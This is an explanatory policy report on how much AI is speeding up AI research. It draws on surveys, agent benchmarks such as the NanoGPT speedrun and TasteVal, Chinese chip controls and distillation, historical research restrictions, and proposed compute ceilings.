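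*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey question in which respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. Their answers were fairly even, though, and gave every input a substantial role.

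Computing came first partly because the question defined "half" differently for it. For the other inputs, "half" meant half the amount, but for computing it meant that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of computing had really fallen 100-fold, respondents had to imagine a tenfold fall, so a fixed budget would have bought a tenth as much computing. Whenever the real fall is more than fourfold, this definition cuts computing by more than half.

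The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce algorithms. Grace and colleagues received more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. The answers date from October 2023, when research effort was still mostly human.

An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), covered adding computing instead of removing it. Just over half of the participants (51.2 per cent) thought unlimited computing would at least double the rate of progress. The rest did not, so many experts at the time evidently thought something other than computing would soon hold research back.

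Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, lists three possible bottlenecks: computing power for large experiments, collecting real-world data, and waiting for experiments to finish. The interviewees expected AI to help more with small experiments, where the main constraint is the time it takes to write the code.

### Forecasts of faster progress

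AI Impacts also asked about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 53 per cent gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow, within some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace.

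The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Both groups thought that the supply of computing hardware was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and that better post-training was the most likely source of faster growth. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent. Much of the disagreement between the groups was therefore about whether AI would become that capable.

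The sample is tiny, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. Similar forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger panel, in which the median expert predicted that AI would score 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

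### What staff say AI adds

Many researchers now use AI every day and can report how it affects their work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked separately about the speed and the value of their work, because AI can make people much faster at tasks that hardly matter. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of data in minutes instead of days, even though the project barely needed one.

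The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

Anthropic's staff have given a higher figure. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives a productivity gain of about fourfold, based on what METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how much longer their present tasks would take without AI. That would overstate the gain, because it would count tasks they would have skipped without AI.

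People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. The developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average. A developer making an error of that size might believe that AI had cut a task's length by 20 per cent when it had added 20 per cent. AI slowed these developers down on average, but the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is better evidence about people's judgement than about current AI.

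METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the 2026 survey. METR looked into seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to.

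Records of output avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But nobody knows how much the extra code improves the company's models.

### AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

Another approach is to test what AI can do alone. In July 2026, METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It compared AI agents with human contributors by how much each improvement cost. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

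METR first estimated the cost of human labour. Two leading contributors told it that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and cut the training time by 9.8 per cent in total, or roughly 14 hours for each one per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions, then scaled up the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The two methods together gave about 16 hours for each one per cent, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

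The effort needed for a given percentage gain hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the economic model described earlier, this would mean that β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, is near zero. Constant effort would then produce constant percentage gains, so freezing effort at its current level would not slow progress. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of effort are weak.

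Computing was not the main constraint either. Each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". This fits the evidence that some useful ideas need few chips, but the model in the contest is far smaller than any frontier model.

METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Each could use 32 chips at once, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two results depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

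| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that roughly $250,000 of human labour went into the contest, far more than even the largest of these sums. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster, the same gain as one or two human contributions.

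The agents stalled because they kept looking for the same kind of improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. They clear those branches quickly, and spending more money on them after that does not help. People are slower at first but can reach higher branches. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", whereas people also find changes that are useful elsewhere.

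The maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others worked only for the contest's exact target, such as one that froze part of the model once it had almost reached that target. But a few changes were good. GPT-5.5 measured where time was being lost and rewrote the data-loading code, which is the sort of improvement human contributors often make.

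These results may understate what AI contributes in practice. Earlier contributors had already used AI on the record that METR chose, so some of the easiest improvements had already been found. METR's set-up probably wasted money on experiments, though METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much. The test also leaves out people working with AI, who might do better than either alone.

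### Designing experiments

The agents in METR's test had to both think of experiments and carry them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two to measure what researchers call taste, which here means choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or five days have passed.

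Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Many had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, but they had the same AI system to write their code. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

A model's score depends on how much experimental compute it needs. If the best expert reaches a result after 40 hours of chip time and the model matches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

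The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The quality of the final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much sooner.

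Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the AI models' submissions. They had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts found none either. The human experts' submissions also contained no such inventions, and 92 per cent of them only tuned or combined known methods, so the result doesn't show that the experts were more inventive than the models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

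The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Such mistakes would do more damage at the frontier, where a company may rely on a misleading result in a very expensive training run.

Real research also lacks a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts might also have done worse with the scoring hidden, since they did not attempt that harder version. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on.

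Opus 4.8 looks much better on TasteVal than on NanoGPT. Its TasteVal multiplier was 0.84, close to that of the best experts, but it soon fell behind people on NanoGPT. The TasteVal tasks were new, so there were plenty of easy improvements to find in 40 hours, whereas NanoGPT contributors had been making the easy improvements for almost two years. Frontier research includes both sorts of work, and AI probably adds most where a company has a new problem and a quick way to check the answer. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model METR tested on NanoGPT, so the gap there may have narrowed.

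A TasteVal multiplier of 2 has roughly the same effect as a chip that runs experiments twice as fast, so better AI judgement could offset part of a cut in experimental compute. More reasoning might do the same. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, which raised its total cost by 53 per cent and its multiplier by 38 per cent. The interval for that gain includes zero, but if the gain is real, companies can substitute inference compute for experimental compute. However, the multiplier measures time saved when experiments run one after another, and a laboratory with a large cluster runs many at once.

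### Is AI adding enough to sustain its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15 per cent more research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This figure comes from two estimates. A one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If the returns to research are 1, acceleration sustains itself when that gain also increases research effort by at least one per cent. An extra 0.065 points must therefore increase research effort by at least one per cent, so a whole point must increase it by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065).

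To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI did not raise productivity with the first model and quadrupled it with the second, as Anthropic's staff had reported for Mythos Preview. If every point raises productivity by the same percentage, each adds about nine per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

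If the true gain was twofold, as some of METR's respondents reported, the increase is only 4.4 per cent per point. Both figures also hold only if research effort rises as much as staff productivity, but effort depends on computing too. If labour makes up a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises effort by only 59 per cent, or about three per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

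TasteVal, published a month later, suggests how fast one part of the contribution is growing. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the same index, or about 16 per cent per point (95 per cent interval roughly 8 to 25 per cent). Before then it grew by about 4.5 per cent per point.

The 16 per cent looks like enough to pass the threshold, but it applies only to the use of experimental compute. If experiments make up two thirds of research effort, it adds about 11 per cent to effort per point. Faster coding and other AI labour would add more. But the 16 per cent holds only if companies get the same benefit in experiments thousands of times larger and let AI design them. While a model is worse than the company's own researchers, improving its taste may add nothing, because the researchers would ignore its advice.

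Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming the trend carries over to frontier research. The model's median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

METR's study of Anthropic offers broader evidence because it covers a real company's progress, and its result is hard to explain if AI contributed almost nothing. But Anthropic was also adding people and chips, so the study cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating without those additions. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research.

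### What companies could measure

Outsiders cannot settle this question with public data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on people, experiments, data and inference compute for research, how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could release most of these numbers without revealing its methods.

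Benchmark scores of released models show an acceleration only after it has happened, whereas a company can see a rise in its inference spending at once. But higher spending doesn't prove that the AI labour is useful. Measuring an expenditure horizon on the company's own research problems would help show whether it is, until agents become better value than people at every budget and the measure stops working.

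METR argues that surveys would be more useful if companies asked about value instead of speed, and asked the managers who decide how much to spend on AI tools. It also suggests taking AI away from some people for a month to test how much they would give up to keep it. The median answer in METR's survey was 29 per cent of a month's salary. Randomised trials remain the best check, but METR expects them to become more expensive as the gap grows between how long work takes without AI and with it.

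### When headcount stops measuring research

For most of AI's history, the number of researchers was a reasonable measure of research labour, but it is becoming a poor one because a company can increase its research labour without hiring more people, by running more or better AI systems. An analyst who counted only people would then see steady or faster progress from what looked like the same effort, and wrongly conclude that ideas had become easier to find.

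The effect of a limit on staff depends on how companies use AI. If AI only makes each person more productive, halving the staff still halves the labour, however large the gain from AI, but if AI works without people, its labour remains when they leave. The surveys of staff mostly concern AI as an assistant, so a fourfold gain in productivity would not by itself make a staff limit ineffective. Tests of AI working alone are more relevant to whether a limit would work.

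The earlier calculation of the effect of a staff cut can include this AI labour. The figures below are based on the assumptions that research effort triples every year, labour makes up a third of it, and AI researchers can fully replace human ones.

| AI labour before the cut | Fall in research effort when human staff halve | Permanent delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 2.5 months |
| Equal to human labour | 9% | 1 month |
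| Four times human labour | 3.5% | 12 days |

No company has published enough to show which row it is in. The NanoGPT results suggest that AI working alone still contributed little to mature problems in mid-2026, while TasteVal suggests that it can already replace experts in designing small experiments with clear goals. Full replacement is too strong an assumption in either case, because people still choose the problems and catch many of the mistakes.

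A company under a staff limit would presumably keep the people who are best at those tasks and automate the rest of the work. The limit would then have less effect than the drop in headcount suggests, unless it was strict enough to remove people whose work AI could not do. A regulator who wanted to limit total research labour would also have to count AI labour, which means looking at the inference compute companies use for research.

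## What happened when research was restricted or lost resources

Most of the evidence so far comes from models, surveys and periods when research was growing. Governments and scientists have also deliberately restricted research. Some of these restrictions are useful natural experiments because similar work continued elsewhere without them. A field may keep progressing under a restriction because the lost research did not matter much, or because other people did it instead. These explanations have very different implications for slowing AI, so it is important to know whether the work moved elsewhere.

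### Chip controls and the gap between Chinese and American AI

Since 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 to China. The controls restrict computing but not people or published ideas, so they are the closest case within AI to a deliberate cut in one input. Chinese developers have much less computing than the American leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

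The best Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind the best American ones. Most of them are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index of many benchmarks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. Raschka counts the lag up to the current date, so it had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026 and will keep growing until a better open model appears.

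The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, even though Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Access to chips is evidently not enough to keep a developer near it.

Other tests give longer lags. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the apparent closeness may therefore come from tuning models to public tests.

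None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access to chips. The economic model described earlier gives a rough comparison, again assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency triples each year and the returns to research are 1. A company with a tenth of the leader's training compute and research effort that learned nothing from others would be about 21 months behind. If it had all the leader's methods but still only a tenth of the training compute, it would be about 11 months behind.

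The measured lags are shorter than either figure. Chinese developers must therefore be getting more than just methods from the leaders, have better access to computing than the spending figures indicate, or make unusually good use of the computing they have. There is some evidence for each explanation.

### Copying, distillation and rented chips

Developers can copy each other's methods quickly. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing. American companies can copy Chinese methods too, especially when the models are open, and a developer that copies a method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing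 for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders, but how much it helps depends on the test. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 produced a several-fold saving in compute on difficult science questions and a more than hundredfold saving on a mathematics test. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities.

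That estimate roughly fits the size of the gap. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average eight points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, eight points corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference in compute, while a developer with a tenth of the compute would be 15 points behind. Distillation and everything else would have to make up the remaining factor of about three. This is only a consistency check, because the tenfold figure compares the total spending of particular companies, not the training compute of the models on the index.

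Companies disagree about how much distillation has happened. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, its July model, and credits design changes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation helped but is far from the full explanation, and attributes many of the model's gains to its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model.

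The controls also didn't cut Chinese companies off from American chips entirely. Smugglers brought some into China, though nobody knows how many, and companies could legally rent others in foreign data centres. Moonshot, for example, rents the computing it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. The lag therefore shows how Chinese developers performed when their access to American chips was restricted and more expensive.

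A short lag is also compatible with computing being very important. In the economic model, a follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's resources stays a fixed time behind, and a one-off cut also causes a fixed delay. A follower that distils a leading model also benefits from the computing used to make that model. If a rule cut computing at the leading companies, their followers would have less to copy and would slow down too.

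Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to look for methods suited to small models, and Chinese developers provide a partial test of this. DeepSeek invented techniques that save compute, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. But Moonshot made its model much larger, so the shortage of compute has not stopped all developers from scaling up.

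### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the US began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Moonshot usually has a major release about every six months. The Business Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because China does not have enough spare capacity to replace it. Each release might then be a larger improvement. An elasticity can't be calculated from this forecast because outsiders do not know what share of its computing Moonshot would lose.

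The rule may provide better evidence than the original controls because it affects some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones. If the companies that relied most on renting fall behind the rest in 2027, less access to computing power will be a likely cause.

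American companies made distillation harder at about the same time, which complicates the comparison. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but delayed it, and one source partly blamed the new safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these safeguards to slow smaller updates first, because those updates depend on post-training. He expects the computing limits to do more harm to the large training runs behind new flagship models. The order in which releases are delayed may therefore help to separate the two causes.

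The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the two measures could widen the lag to nine months. Huawei's chips could eventually narrow it, but its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Chan expects the gap to grow in the near term while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

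### Limits on stem-cell funding

The best measurements of a restriction's effect come from biology. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. The funding could only support work on cell lines that already existed, but researchers could still use other money to work on new lines. The restriction lasted until March 2009.

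*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998, and scientists considered them about equally important in 2001. Their methods were so different that researchers could not easily switch fields. Furman and colleagues counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They used these counts to measure how far American output on stem cells fell relative to foreign output, after allowing for any similar change in RNA interference.

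| Period | American stem-cell output relative to the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | no measurable gap |

Over the whole period, output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The recovery began before much state funding had arrived. Output at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors were affected less than those with only American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude from these patterns and from interviews with researchers that scientists found other money or worked with partners in countries with looser rules.

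The estimate compares American authors with foreign ones, so some of the shortfall could reflect faster growth abroad. There is evidence for this in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), which cites interviews in China, India and Brazil where people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries.

Vakili and colleagues found that the policy had no significant overall effect on American research. They counted 1,847 stem-cell papers published between 1999 and 2010, and American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same share as in RNA interference. Both studies found an early lag, but the field published only 42 papers in its first five years, so the early shortfall hardly affects the decade's total. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser,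 Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also reported a consistently high American contribution. Most likely, the policy delayed American work by a few years and American researchers then mostly caught up.

Collaboration abroad played a large part. Almost 30 per cent of American stem-cell papers had foreign co-authors. Between 2002 and 2010, American stem-cell researchers worked with partners from countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners from restrictive countries. In the other fields, the ratio was 1.5. American states also provided $250 million in 2007, and the work became concentrated in the states that funded it, above all California.

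The policy had a clearer effect on the research it targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that American scientists did less work on creating new cell lines, which federal money could no longer support. Even this work recovered after 2005, with help from partners in more permissive countries.

Stricter national rules seem to have held better. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, most of which banned some embryonic stem-cell research, contributed to 11 per cent of papers in that field but 28 per cent of other stem-cell papers over the same years. Some of this difference may reflect public attitudes rather than law. The figures also show that a strict limit on one kind of research can leave related kinds unharmed. Furman and colleagues decided against using animal and adult stem cells as their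 main comparison because researchers who lost funding could move into that work.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a restriction on academic grants. It would have less effect than the stem-cell policy did, because private companies pay for most frontier AI research.

### Pauses in genetic engineering and virus research

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Western researchers appear to have largely observed the pause, but Soviet scientists continued such experiments. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments.

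The delay can't be measured directly because there is no comparable field that went unrestricted. It was probably short, since the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, although the rules that followed also required laboratories to build safer facilities. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. Asilomar is evidence that scientists can hold back briefly while they agree on precautions, but it does not show that they would accept years of slower progress.

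Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how dangerous strains might arise. In January 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue, though an American laboratory that continued risked losing future federal grants.

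The pause affected too few projects for a count of papers to be a good measure of how much the field slowed. It probably constrained research more than the stem-cell limit did, because few private investors or American states wanted to fund the paused experiments. The pause ended when the government introduced a special review for proposals of this kind.

### Secret patents and controls on cryptography

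Restrictions on sharing knowledge let researchers keep their staff and equipment but stop them from building on each other's results. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who broke an order could lose the patent and go to prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945.

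*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared companies that received many secrecy orders with less affected ones. Those with many orders moved their patenting into other areas, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was strongest in companies that were outside the government's wartime research programme and had no government customer for inventions they could not sell elsewhere. Large companies were less affected. The companies did not necessarily invent less, because they may have kept some inventions as trade secrets.

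Gross also found that later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been kept secret for a long time, apparently because a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. In an earlier version of the research, cited in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which had usually been kept secret longer.

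The orders kept the inventions secret. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until the war ended. Restricting publication can therefore keep knowledge secret and slow later work, but it also slows harmless inventions that would have used the same knowledge.

American controls on cryptography were less successful. From 1954, the US treated encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. But in 1976 academic researchers published public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and a practical version followed within two years. Scientists at Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ had discovered similar methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997. Their secrecy delayed the rest of the world by only a few years, because others found the same ideas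 independently.

The controls had more effect on products. American companies sold weaker encryption abroad for years, while activists shared strong encryption on the internet and printed the code in books. A US court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000. Researchers kept making discoveries throughout, but without a comparison we can't tell whether they would have made more without the controls.

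### What made restrictions hold, and whether AI fits

Restrictions are more effective when few people can do the restricted work. Every American patent application passed through one office, and only a handful of governments could afford an atomic bomb project. Similarly, only a few companies can pay for the largest AI training runs. But the measured lags suggest that other developers reach the leaders' level within three to ten months, so a limit that stopped only the leaders would hold back the frontier only until the others caught up. After that, the others would have no better models to copy and would have to make their own discoveries. This would probably slow them down, but nobody has measured by how much.

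Restrictions are also easier to enforce when the work requires visible materials. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to produce, while an encryption method can be printed on a T-shirt. AI research depends on both physical equipment and methods. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, and officials can track shipments, but customers in other countries can rent the chips remotely. The US took four years to restrict such rentals. New methods leave much less to inspect, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more computing speed to develop than a single server provides.

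How hard scientists try to get round a rule depends partly on whether they agree with it. Berg's group proposed the recombinant DNA pause themselves. Many stem-cell researchers opposed the 2001 limit, and those with the best connections found ways to continue. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around restrictions most often when a field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reasons for the restriction. AI research meets the first two conditions.

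Opinion is divided on the third. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* supported work on pacing, which is a smaller commitment than giving up their own experiments. The biologists of 1974 postponed only a limited set of experiments for a few months, when their field had little commercial revenue to lose. Automation may make agreement among scientists less important in AI, because a company with AI systems capable of doing research could continue even if many of its human staff refused to take part.

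## Limits on computing power and on kinds of research

A government that wanted to slow AI could restrict training compute, experimental compute, AI labour, researchers, or the ideas researchers share. The estimates below of how much AI would slow use the earlier economic model, with the same growth rates, λ and β both set to 1, and computing making up two thirds of research effort.

### A ceiling on training compute

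The most direct rule is a ban on training runs above a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), includes such a ban. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

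| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve them, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training runs below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
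| Clusters of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Owners must keep them in declared facilities open to inspectors |

The ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can already download. People could keep using such models, but they would need an exemption to train a new one with that much computing power.

The limit on clusters makes cheating slow. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a banned training run of 10^24 operations would take them about two years. But they could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in ten weeks.

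The US and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change them at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body could also exempt, even from the 10^24 ceiling, safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe. Each government would enforce the rules at home.

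By the earlier estimates, holding training compute constant would cut the growth of effective compute by 58 to 79 per cent. A ceiling below the size of current frontier runs would slow progress more at first, because companies could not train a better model until improved methods made up for the lost compute.

Those improvements would gradually undermine a fixed ceiling. Suppose training a model today takes ten times the permitted compute. If efficiency triples every year, developers could legally train an equally good model after about two years. But the relevant rate is how fast the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, which MIRI put at about 20-fold a year. At that rate, developers could legally match the model after only nine months. Some of this decline comes from distillation, which would still be possible because existing models would stay in use.

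Scher and colleagues make a similar calculation for chips. If efficiency triples every year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. If the threshold starts at 16 H100s, they would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring home computers on moral grounds, so they want to restrict research as well.

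### A minimum share of computing for customers

A ceiling on single training runs does not limit most research computing, since final runs accounted for only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's total in 2024. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for the US government, two of which apply to research computing as a whole.

One is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing to run existing models for customers. They could not train new models or run experiments, although their staff could still find cheaper ways to run the models they had. Companies might also generate large amounts of training data before the pause to use afterwards. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce a rule that allows some training.

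Under such a rule, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so the customer minimum takes computing away from research without reducing the supply to users. Hospitals and businesses could keep using the models they have, perhaps at lower prices. AI companies would keep earning revenue but would have less computing for their own useful projects, such as specialised scientific models, and customers would wait longer for better general models.

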